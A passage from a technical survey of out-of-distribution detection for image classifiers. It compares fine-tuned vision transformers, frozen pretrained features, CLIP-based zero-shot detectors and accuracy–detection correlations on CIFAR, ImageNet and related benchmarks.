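OODformer uses the same variant of the Mahalanobis score as Winkens and colleagues, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. This cannot work on CIFAR-100 exactly as Koner and colleagues write it, because each class has only 500 training images, too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 768 features. An implementation has to work around this, for example by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

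On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, OODformer reached 96.1% with the distance and 88.9% with softmax. In the reverse direction, it reached 98.6% with the distance and 97.7% with softmax. Koner and colleagues describe the distance results as gains of 17.8 and 5.2 points over the best earlier results, but their comparison leaves out OpenHybrid, over which the gains are 10.5 and 3.5 points.

The two teams' results agree closely, which suggests that the details of the method matter little. Fort and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that fine-tuning worked better without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but Koner and colleagues used augmentation and did equally well. Koner and colleagues also tried other distances with a CIFAR-10 network. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors, came very close to the Mahalanobis score.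 Euclidean distance did somewhat worse, but the choice of distance changed results by only about two points.

Their evidence for the attribute-based explanation is much weaker. They show that attention concentrates on the vehicle in a picture of a truck, a known class, and on the sky and water in a picture of a mountain, an unknown class. Two pictures are not enough to establish that the detector works because of attention.

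The 2021 scores are still a reference point for fine-tuned models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares them with its own result of 94.3% from a newer network without fine-tuning.

### The comparison with people

The human estimate of 96% comes from a test that Fort and colleagues ran on themselves. A program showed 20 test images at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the person clicked on those in one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The person knew the names of the classes but had seen no examples. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave AUROCs of 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, with an average of 95.90% weighted by the number of images.

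This figure looks almost identical to the hybrid network's 96.23%, but the two measure different things. The network gives every image a graded score, while a click is a yes-or-no answer. If pairs with the same answer count as half right, the AUROC of yes-or-no answers is simply

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{share of CIFAR-10 images clicked}+\text{share of CIFAR-100 images not clicked}\big).$$

An AUROC of 95.9% therefore means that the person was wrong about 4.1% of the time, averaged over the two groups. At the threshold where the hybrid flags 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also flags 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 images, so its average error is almost 12%. Another threshold might do better. But if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an AUROC of about 99.3% to match the person's 4.1% average error, so by this measure the person was still well ahead.

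The person's task, recognising ten classes and rejecting everything else, is also closer to CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, where the hybrid scored 98.52%. The test doesn't measure how much people differ, because only the researchers took it. It does show that even someone who knows all the objects gets some of these tiny pictures wrong. The human score is not an upper limit for detectors, and ViT-L/16 exceeded it.

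### The remaining errors

Fort and colleagues also looked at the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest anomaly scores, which are the detector's worst misses. The first two were labelling errors in CIFAR-10, a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Another was a tractor labelled as a truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists fox, kangaroo and tractor among CIFAR-100's classes, so the detector was right to accept these images even though they count as mistakes on the benchmark.

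The next group after the mislabelled animals was automobiles and trucks whose features were closest to those of CIFAR-100 buses and streetcars. Many of the CIFAR-10 automobiles are vans, and the CIFAR-100 class "bus" also contains vans. CIFAR-10 trucks also overlap with CIFAR-100 pickup trucks. According to Krizhevsky, the class "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickups. These definitions separate trucks from pickups, but some of the vehicles look alike at 32 by 32 pixels.

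Some errors on house numbers were equally understandable. The digits with the lowest anomaly scores for the CIFAR-100 network were 2s, 5s and 6s in a wiggly typeface, which resembled pictures in the class "worm". One digit on a deep blue background was closest to the class "cloud".

Fort and colleagues conclude that the overlap between some classes limits the performance of any model. It does, but a rough calculation suggests that labelling errors account for only a small part of the 3.8 points missing from a perfect score. If a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image looks like an ordinary CIFAR-100 image, the model will rank it wrongly in about half of its pairings with CIFAR-100 images. To explain the whole shortfall, about 750 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would have to be mislabelled, and Fort and colleagues show only a few.

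Overlapping classes are probably more important, although they don't make higher scores impossible either. The same network exceeded 99% once Fort and colleagues gave it ten labelled examples of each CIFAR-10 class. Examples can teach a detector how the two datasets separate trucks from pickup trucks. Without them, a CIFAR-100 network cannot learn how large a vehicle must be before it stops counting as a pickup, so any boundary it uses is partly arbitrary.

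### What 96% means in use

When the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images, the hybrid network wrongly flags 18.73% of ID images on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. This rate, the FPR95 as defined here, can be used to estimate false alarms in a working system.

Suppose that this system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD and resemble CIFAR-10. It catches 95 of them. It also flags 18.73% of the 9,900 ID images, which makes about 1,854 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 20 is correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD images and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

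$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The next table applies this formula to other results for the same type of network, again with 100 OOD images in 10,000. The Textures dataset contains close-up pictures of surfaces and patterns.

| Task and score | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 18.73% | 1,854 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, MSP | 37.73% | 3,735 | 2.5% |
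| CIFAR-100 versus Places365, Mahalanobis | 29.22% | 2,893 | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 versus SVHN, Mahalanobis | 8.42% | 834 | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 6.89% | 682 | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 versus Textures, Mahalanobis | 0.05% | 5 | 95.0% |

MSP has an AUROC only about four points lower than the Mahalanobis score, but it produces twice as many false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be correct.

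This problem is hard to see on the benchmark, which has equal numbers of ID and OOD images. At the same threshold, 84% of the images the hybrid flags there are OOD, but this drops to 36% if only one image in ten is OOD. The calculation also assumes that the threshold can be set to catch 95% of OOD images, which requires examples of them. In practice, a team may have only ID images and have to choose the false-alarm rate instead, without knowing how many OOD images the system will miss.

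A system with many false alarms can still be useful if checking an image takes little effort. In the example with 100 OOD images, people would have to review 1,949 of the 10,000 images, about a fifth. Only five of the other 8,051 would be OOD, or 0.06%, compared with 1% of the full set.

Some of the false alarms may also be helpful, because a person who reviews a flagged image can correct the label if the classifier got it wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues for this reason that a test should not penalise a detector for flagging ID images that the classifier gets wrong. With an accuracy of 91.71%, the hybrid would misclassify about 820 of the 9,900 ID images. Even if the system flagged all 820, it would still flag more than 1,000 ID images that it had classified correctly.

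The Mahalanobis score is also worse than MSP at detecting such mistakes. In the same paper's experiments with ViTs fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it distinguished misclassified from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 83.0%, compared with 90.3% for MSP. A team that switches from MSP to the Mahalanobis score to catch more unknown objects may therefore miss more of the classifier's errors on familiar ones.

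## How well do pretrained features work without fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a classifier requires labelled images of the known classes and produces a separate copy of the network for every task. A detector can avoid both by using the pretrained network's features unchanged. The first strong results from this approach were on a simpler task called one-class detection and came in early 2020, over a year before those from the fine-tuned ViTs.

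### One-class detection

In one-class detection, all the training images belong to a single normal class, and the detector must flag everything else. The usual test takes one class of CIFAR-10 as normal, say ships. The detector receives 5,000 training images of ships, then scores the 10,000 test images, 1,000 of ships and 9,000 of the other nine classes. The test is repeated with each class as the normal one, and the result is the average of the ten AUROCs.

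One-class detection is mostly easier than CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. Frogs and cats look nothing like ships, whereas a CIFAR-100 detector misses a CIFAR-10 truck if it resembles any of the hundred known classes. But a one-class detector can't learn from labels, because all its training images would have the same label. Researchers therefore train the network on other tasks. RotNet detectors, for example, learn from normal images to recognise how far a picture has been rotated, and flag test images on which they do this badly.

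### Nearest-neighbour scoring

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, left out the training altogether. They took a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, that others had pretrained on ImageNet, and stored its features for every normal training image. The anomaly score of a new image $x$ is its average squared distance to the $k$ closest stored images, whose features form the set $N_k(x)$:

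$$S_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\in N_k(x)}\lVert f-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

With $k=2$, which usually worked best, a ship whose two nearest stored ships lie at squared distances of 4 and 6 scores 5, while a frog whose two nearest lie at 20 and 24 scores 22. Unlike the original Mahalanobis score, this rule needs no class labels and does not assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

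Frozen features with this score reached 92.5% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for the best RotNet detector in the comparison, and did better on seven of the ten classes. They did worst on birds and cats (85.5% each) and best on automobiles (97.7%). Because there is no training, the result is the same every time, whereas repeated runs of the fine-tuned ViT differed by many points. Replacing the 5,000 stored images with a single average lowered the result only to 91.9%, so each class must form a fairly compact cluster in the pretrained features.

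The method's average AUROC fell from 92.5% to 71.7% when Bergman and colleagues reversed the test, treating nine classes as normal, without class labels, and the tenth as the anomaly. This is probably because most CIFAR-10 classes closely resemble another class. When automobiles are the normal class, trucks are only one of nine kinds of anomaly, and the other eight are easier to detect, but when trucks are the anomaly, every anomalous image has automobiles as near neighbours. The reversed test is closer to ordinary OOD detection, so the 92.5% is weak evidence of how well the method would separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

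### Adapting the features without making them collapse

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, confirmed that this simple method beat complex self-supervised detectors, including on images unlike those in ImageNet. On aerial photos, for instance, it scored 93.0%, compared with 73.3% for RotNet. They then tried to improve the features by training the network further on the normal images. Without labels, the natural objective is to pull the features $\psi(x)$ of all normal images towards a fixed centre $c$, usually their initial average:

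$$L=\sum_{x}\lVert\psi(x)-c\rVert^2.$$

A network can minimise this loss by giving every image the features $c$, but then it cannot distinguish anomalies from normal images. Long before this collapse, the network starts to lose distinctions it learned in pretraining. An earlier detector, Deep SVDD, removed the constant terms from the network's layers to prevent collapse. When Reiss and colleagues replaced its whole adaptation step with a simple linear rescaling of the features, the AUROC only fell from 64.8% to 64.6%.

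The simplest of PANDA's three ways to prevent collapse is to stop training early, after 15 epochs on CIFAR-10. This gave 96.2% on CIFAR-10 but 91.9% on a dataset of cats and dogs, where the frozen features gave 96.0%. A more careful version saves a copy of the network every five epochs and scores the test image with each copy. It divides the image's distance from the centre by the average distance of the training images, then keeps the largest ratio. This gave 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.7% on cats and dogs.

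The last method, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most in pretraining. If $\theta_i^0$ is a weight's pretrained value and $\theta_i$ its new value, training minimises

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the pretraining loss with respect to weight $i$, so it is large where a small change would do most damage to ImageNet classification. This version reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on cats and dogs.

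Two later papers from the same group extended this work. In *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, Reiss and Hoshen (2021) found that ordinary contrastive training quickly degrades pretrained features. Normal images start in a small region of the feature space, and the contrastive objective spreads them out, which makes anomalies harder to detect. They addressed this by measuring the angles between images from the centre of the normal features instead of from the origin. In *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used DINO, a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels.

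The table gives the average AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Training data | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Normal images | 64.7 |
| Deep SVDD | Normal images | 64.8 |
| RotNet (multi-head) | Normal images | 90.1 |
| CSI | Normal images | 94.3 |
| Frozen ResNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet | 92.5 |
| PANDA | ImageNet, then normal images | 96.2 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | ImageNet, then normal images | 98.6 |
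| Frozen DINO, nearest neighbours | ImageNet without labels | 97.1 |
| DINO with further training | ImageNet without labels, then normal images | 98.4 |

The contrastive detector CSI, trained from scratch, beat the frozen ResNet, so pretraining alone was not enough to outperform it. The better frozen features from DINO beat both CSI and PANDA. The 2022 paper lists the mean-shifted method at 97.2%, but the method's own paper reports 98.6%, so gaps of a point or so near the top of the table mean little.

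Pretraining did not help every kind of detector. Starting RotNet from ImageNet weights lowered its score from 90.1% to 86.6%. RotNet relies on the network failing to recognise the rotation of anomalies, and pretrained features raised its accuracy on anomalies from 51.6% to 61.3% without improving it on normal images. The type of pretraining also matters. Features from a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, scored only 78.1% on one-class CIFAR-10, although this kind of pretraining had helped object detection on COCO. The nearest neighbours found with these features often matched in colour rather than content.

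### Frozen features on the CIFAR pairs

By 2026, frozen features had nearly caught up with the fine-tuned ViTs of 2021 on the CIFAR pairs. Barkley and colleagues used a simplified Mahalanobis score that ignores class labels and uses one average and one covariance matrix for all the known images. On CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, a frozen ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels scored 86.9% this way, far below the 98.4% that Fort and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning the same type of network. DINOv3, a more recent family of networks pretrained without labels, scored 86.4% with its small version, 92.3% with its base version and 97.0% with its large one.

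The 94.3% result in the harder direction, CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, came from the large DINOv3 and a different score, ReSCOPED. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, on the frozen features of the known images. It uses that model to estimate the slope and curvature of the density of known images around a new image, and flags the image if the ratio of the two is unusual. With the large DINOv3, ReSCOPED did no better than the simple score on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 (96.9% against 97.0%).

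Fine-tuning may even worsen OOD detection when the pretrained features are already good. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 without fine-tuning detected OOD images about as well as a more complex method. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets.

### Detection from class names alone

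Fort and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no training images of the known classes, only their names. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks pretrained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with the name of each class.

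The similarity between an image $x$ and a candidate name $T_i$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $z_i=z_{\mathrm{text}}(T_i)\cdot z_{\mathrm{image}}(x)$. Softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities, as in an ordinary classifier.

Fort and colleagues put the names of the known and OOD classes into one list and use the total probability of the OOD names as the anomaly score. Suppose that, for a picture of a truck, "pickup truck" has a weight $\exp(z_i)$ of 8 and the other 99 CIFAR-100 names have a combined weight of 2. With only these names, "pickup truck" gets a probability of 80% and the image looks familiar. If the ten CIFAR-10 names add a weight of 30, mostly from "truck", the known names' share falls to 10/40, or 25%, and the anomaly score is 75%.

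The table shows the results in percent. If only the known names are used, their probabilities always sum to 100%, so the baseline must use another score, presumably MSP.

| Task | Known names only | With OOD names |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 versus SVHN | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 versus SVHN | 96.90 | 99.95 |

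For SVHN, the only OOD name was "number". With OOD names, the AUROC is the same whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is treated as known, because CLIP compares each image with the same 110 names and swapping the known group only reverses the ranking. The 94.68% therefore measures how well CLIP classifies images as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 when given both lists of names, not how well it detects something unforeseen.

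A deployed detector may not have the second list, the names of the OOD classes. Fort and colleagues present the method as a weak form of outlier exposure, for when a team can name the likely outliers but has no pictures of them. A wildlife camera's operators may well expect hikers and cars, but they can't list every object that might appear. When Fort and colleagues replaced the OOD names with "the opposite of" followed by each known name, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 fell to 61.37%, below the baseline.

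Later CLIP detectors automatically find substitutes for the names of OOD classes. *NegRefine* (2025) defines the zero-shot version of the task as giving the detector only CLIP and the names of the known classes. The best-known approach, NegLabel, searches a large collection of words for ones whose text features are unlike those of any known name, and uses these "negative labels" in place of the OOD names. This rule suits far-OOD images better than near-OOD ones, because a search for words unlike "pickup truck" will probably not select "truck".

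Recent work chooses the words differently. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) points out that NegLabel selects words by comparing text with text, although the detector later compares images with text. *TINS* (2026) selects words by comparing them with the average features of a few training images from each known class, so it is not purely zero-shot.

Even without negative labels, larger CLIP models do fairly well. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports results on six OOD sets for a CLIP model much larger than the one in the 2021 test. The average AUROC was 89.7% when the confidence score was the highest similarity to any known class name, and 90.1% with the Mahalanobis score. On NINCO, a set of objects outside the ImageNet-1k classes, the figures were 84.0% and 85.2%. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier 69.49%, because the known classes and test images differ from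 those in the CIFAR tests.

### Where the frozen features failed

Reiss and colleagues, who developed PANDA, became the main critics of the idea that better features would solve the whole problem. Their 2022 paper calls CIFAR-10 "virtually solved" and shows that the same methods struggle elsewhere. In one test, bicycles were the anomaly and all other vehicles in COCO were normal. PANDA, the mean-shifted method and DINO all scored between 61% and 62% on whole photos. Cropping the photos to the object raised the scores to between 73% and 77%, so background and other objects accounted for part of the difficulty.

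Scores also depended on the number of normal classes. On a collection of 200 bird species, DINO features scored 93.9% when one species was normal and 74.5% when several were. This is similar to the earlier drop from 92.5% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10. The drop is not inevitable, since the later DINOv3 features scored above 94% with a hundred unlabelled normal classes.

A more lasting objection is that the right answer can depend on what the user wants to detect. One company wants to find new car models in traffic footage, and another wants to find unusual driving. Each company's anomalies are false alarms for the other. The normal images don't show which kind of anomaly the user wants, so no amount of pretraining can determine which images to flag.

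### The no-free-lunch argument

*No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for this objection. Features that record more attributes are more likely to include the one that makes an image anomalous, but every irrelevant attribute adds variation that can hide the anomaly. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of birds with unusually long beaks. If the features also record species, pose and background, ordinary variation in these can hide the difference in beak length.

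Suppose $d$ attributes, $x_1,\dots,x_d$, describe each image. For normal images, the attributes are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Anomalies have the same distribution, except that one attribute shifts by $\Delta$. The detector uses the exact distribution of normal images and flags images that are improbable under it, which are those with a large $\lVert x\rVert^2=x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$. This sum is the Mahalanobis score for a single class.

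For normal images, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, and when $d$ is large it roughly follows a bell curve. If the threshold is $d+y\sqrt{2d}$, the false-alarm rate is $1-\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $y$. This rate doesn't depend on $d$. For anomalies, the mean rises to $d+\Delta^2$ and the variance to $2d+4\Delta^2$, so the share that the detector catches is

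$$\mathrm{TPR}\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{y\sqrt{2d}-\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d+4\Delta^2}}\right).$$

Subtracting the false-alarm rate (FPR) gives, for large $d$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\cdot\frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The anomaly raises the score by a fixed $\Delta^2$, while the random variation in the score grows with $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the number of attributes. The detector's advantage over guessing therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. With one attribute and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects 85% of anomalies that lie three standard deviations from the mean. At the same false-alarm rate, it detects about 16% with 100 attributes and about 8% with 768, the number of features in ViT-B/16.

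The result depends heavily on the assumption that the added attributes are unrelated to the anomaly. If every attribute shifted by a small amount $\delta$, $\Delta^2$ would equal $d\delta^2$, and the detector's advantage would at first grow with $\sqrt d$. A new kind of object probably differs from known ones in many features at once, which would explain why larger DINOv3 models did better, not worse, on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100. The original argument applies best to anomalies that affect only a few attributes, such as beak length. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that real data are more complex than their model, and that labelled anomalies would avoid the problem.

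The first experiment used medical records with eight attributes, treating healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies. Adding the attributes in order of relevance improved nearest-neighbour detection up to the fourth attribute, but each further attribute made it worse.

They then tested pretrained image features on pictures of cars and faces, treating one value of an attribute, such as a single facial expression, as normal. For each attribute, they compared nearest-neighbour scoring with a linear classifier that used the same features but was also trained on labelled anomalies. If the classifier scores much higher, the features contain the relevant information but nearest-neighbour scoring does not use it. The table gives the AUROC in percent for DINO features.

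| Attribute | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Camera height above the car | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Person's identity | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

Nearest neighbours detected anomalies in object type or personal identity very well, but did poorly on most other attributes. This supports the general claim that pretrained features make some kinds of anomaly easier to detect than others. The experiment does not test the square-root law, because it never varied the number of features and because a classifier trained on labelled anomalies would be expected to outperform nearest neighbours anyway.

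A detector can also learn which attributes matter from labels for the normal images. Reiss and colleagues, following the method of Fort and colleagues, fine-tuned a pretrained network to classify the normal images by the relevant attribute, in tests where one value of that attribute was anomalous and all others were normal. The nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 54.7% with frozen features to 70.8% for facial expression, and from 87.9% to 96.8% for car model. Fine-tuning on the wrong attribute could make detection much worse. The AUROC for detecting an unfamiliar person fell from 97.5% with frozen features to 72.8% after fine-tuning on the angle of the head.

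## What caused the gain?

The ViT that reached 96% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 differed from earlier networks in several ways. It used attention, it was pretrained on a large collection of labelled photos, and it classified the known classes more accurately. Any of these could have produced the gain. To separate them, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned other pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and scored them in the same way.

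Two of the networks come from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k. BiT R50x1 has 50 layers, and BiT R101x3 has 101 layers that are three times as wide. MLP-Mixer, pretrained on the same data, splits the image into patches like a ViT, but instead of attention it uses ordinary layers to pass information between patches, with the same weights for every image. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 in percent.

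| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | Yes | 87.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 |
| BiT R101x3 | Yes | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Yes | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | Yes | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | No | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |

### Architecture

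Neither pretraining nor classification accuracy alone explains the result. The pretrained BiT R50x1 had an AUROC of 81.71%, below the 85.6% that OpenHybrid reached without any pretraining. BiT R101x3 classified slightly more CIFAR-100 images correctly than the ViT, but its AUROC was 5.4 points lower.

Attention isn't necessary either, since MLP-Mixer, which doesn't use it, came within a quarter of a point of the ViT. The two models probably benefited from something they share. This weakens Koner and colleagues' explanation for OODformer, that attention reveals unknown objects by relating their parts.

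On CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, the two BiT networks, MLP-Mixer and ViT-B/16 classified between 97.4% and 98.1% of the known images correctly. With MSP, the two BiT networks scored 85.9% and 85.3%, compared with 96.3% for MLP-Mixer and 97.7% for ViT-B/16. MSP had already reached 86.4% on older networks without pretraining, so BiT showed no improvement by this measure. The gap was narrower with the Mahalanobis score, at about 95% for BiT and 98% for the others.

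Fort and colleagues infer that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Their experiment shows that the pretrained networks differ, but it can't establish that pretraining helped some more than others, because it included no versions of these networks trained from scratch.

Chance may also account for some of the difference. When other researchers repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment five times, the Mahalanobis score averaged 91.13%, only a point above BiT R101x3. The gap of more than ten points with MSP on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to chance.

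In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared four ViT-B/16 networks with 56 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet-1k, with no larger pretraining set. They used 21 post-hoc scores and eight OOD sets. The ViTs were more accurate but no better at OOD detection on average. That average is somewhat unfair to them because it includes scores that depend on activation patterns typical of ResNets. Distance-based scores held up better. Still, the result gives no sign that the transformer architecture alone makes a model good at detecting OOD images.

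### Labels in pretraining

Fort and colleagues tested whether the ViT needed labelled photos by comparing it with DINO, a ViT pretrained without labels. DINO was less accurate after fine-tuning, so they also stopped the other ViT's fine-tuning early to compare the two at nearly the same accuracy. The ViT pretrained with labels was still better, by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 points with MSP. But DINO beat the previous record holder, OpenHybrid, by about three points, so labelled pretraining was not necessary to break the record.

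The comparison may overstate the value of labels. Fort and colleagues describe their DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but the DINO networks released in 2021 were trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. If they used one of those, the networks they compared differed in the amount of pretraining data as well as in the use of labels. Matching accuracy by stopping early is also artificial, because it compares a half-adapted network with a fully adapted one.

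A separate experiment found that labels had a large effect when the pretraining data contained the OOD classes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) compared MoCo v2, a contrastive network pretrained without labels, to a network pretrained with them. The two had almost the same accuracy on the known classes and did about equally well on OOD classes absent from the pretraining data. On OOD classes present in that data, MoCo v2 scored over 20 points lower. The paper's explanation is that, without labels, images of these classes scatter through the feature space, and some land among the known classes.

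Results from later networks suggest that labels are not essential. When Barkley and colleagues tested frozen features on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, the base version of DINOv3, which was pretrained without labels, beat a ViT-B/16 pretrained with them by more than five points. However, DINOv3 is several years newer and differs in many other ways.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Fort and colleagues saved copies of the ViT at several points during fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and measured the accuracy and AUROC of each. The two rose together, roughly along a straight line. Larger ViTs, which were not used to fit the line, also fell close to it, and data augmentation did not change the relationship. But fine-tuning changes the features in many ways, so a network can become better at both tasks without one improvement causing the other. BiT R101x3 and DINO both have much lower AUROC than ViTs of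 similar accuracy.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, studied the link between classification accuracy and detection without relying on pretraining. Open-set recognition is close to OOD detection, but the system must also classify the images it accepts. They trained a small convolutional network on some classes of a dataset and held out others as unknown, with five different splits per dataset. Across three training methods and several datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

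That figure pools very different datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unknown digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard on both counts, so a strong correlation could arise even if accuracy had no effect on detection within a dataset. The ImageNet experiments avoid this problem because every network had the same known classes. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 unknown classes that were close to the known ones in ImageNet's hierarchy and 1,000 that were further away. Across different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00.

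They suggest that calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, may explain the link. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one, a classifier is perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\hat y=y\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

A classifier is perfectly calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it gets 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence right. Given unlimited data, the usual training objective reaches its minimum when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A network with a lower test error should be closer to that minimum, and so more likely to be unsure when it is wrong. But the objective guarantees calibration only on images of known classes. Krumpl and colleagues later found only a weak correlation (−0.17) between calibration error and OOD detection across their 56 ResNets.

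The practical experiment by Vaze and colleagues is more persuasive. They took the plain classifier that earlier papers had used as a baseline and trained it better, with more training rounds, stronger augmentation, label smoothing and an improved learning schedule. They also replaced MSP with the maximum logit score. Logits are the numbers that enter softmax, so in the notation used for the ViT the anomaly score is

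$$S_{\mathrm{logit}}(x)=-\max_c\big(w_c^{\top}f(x)+b_c\big).$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a two-class network that gives one image logits of 12 and 4 and another 9 and 1 is equally confident about both, at 99.97%. Under the maximum logit score, the second image counts as more unusual because its largest logit is 9 rather than 12. This helps detection because unknown images tend to produce smaller features.

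The next table gives the AUROC in percent for three of the tests. "CIFAR-10" has six known classes and four unknown ones, "CIFAR+50" has four known CIFAR-10 classes and 50 unknown CIFAR-100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. ARPL+CS is a detector built for this task. For each class, it learns a point that represents everything outside that class, and it trains on confusing examples that it generates.

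| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as previously reported | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| MSP, better training | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| OpenHybrid | 95.0 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| ARPL+CS | 91.0 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9 | 96.7 | 82.5 |

Better training alone added 22.4 points to MSP on CIFAR-10 and 25 on Tiny ImageNet. With the maximum logit score, the plain classifier beat the best published results on four of the six standard tests. ARPL+CS also improved with better training, and its average then almost matched the plain classifier's. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's published scores, probably because they trained it for much less time. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods came from comparing them with poorly trained baselines, and closing that gap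 required no extra data.

Once networks are reasonably accurate, higher accuracy no longer predicts better out-of-distribution detection. Krumpl and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and training data, varying only the training method. AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Across all networks and detection scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. The initial rise may not be due to accuracy either, since most of the less accurate networks had trained on deliberately manipulated images.

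A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way classified 75.9% of the ImageNet images correctly and had an average AUROC of 88.9%. Another, trained with a modern recipe, reached 80.9% accuracy but an AUROC of 74.3%. The modern recipe, which includes blending pairs of training images and their labels, compressed the features, so known and unknown images overlapped more.

The decline depended strongly on the detection score. It was steep for scores that rely on unusually large activations and negligible for some others, including the Gram-matrix detector. The combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the score alone. Fort and colleagues' results show the same dependence on a small scale. Switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score raised BiT R101x3 by 6.4 points but BiT R50x1 by only half a point.

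### Pretraining data and recipe

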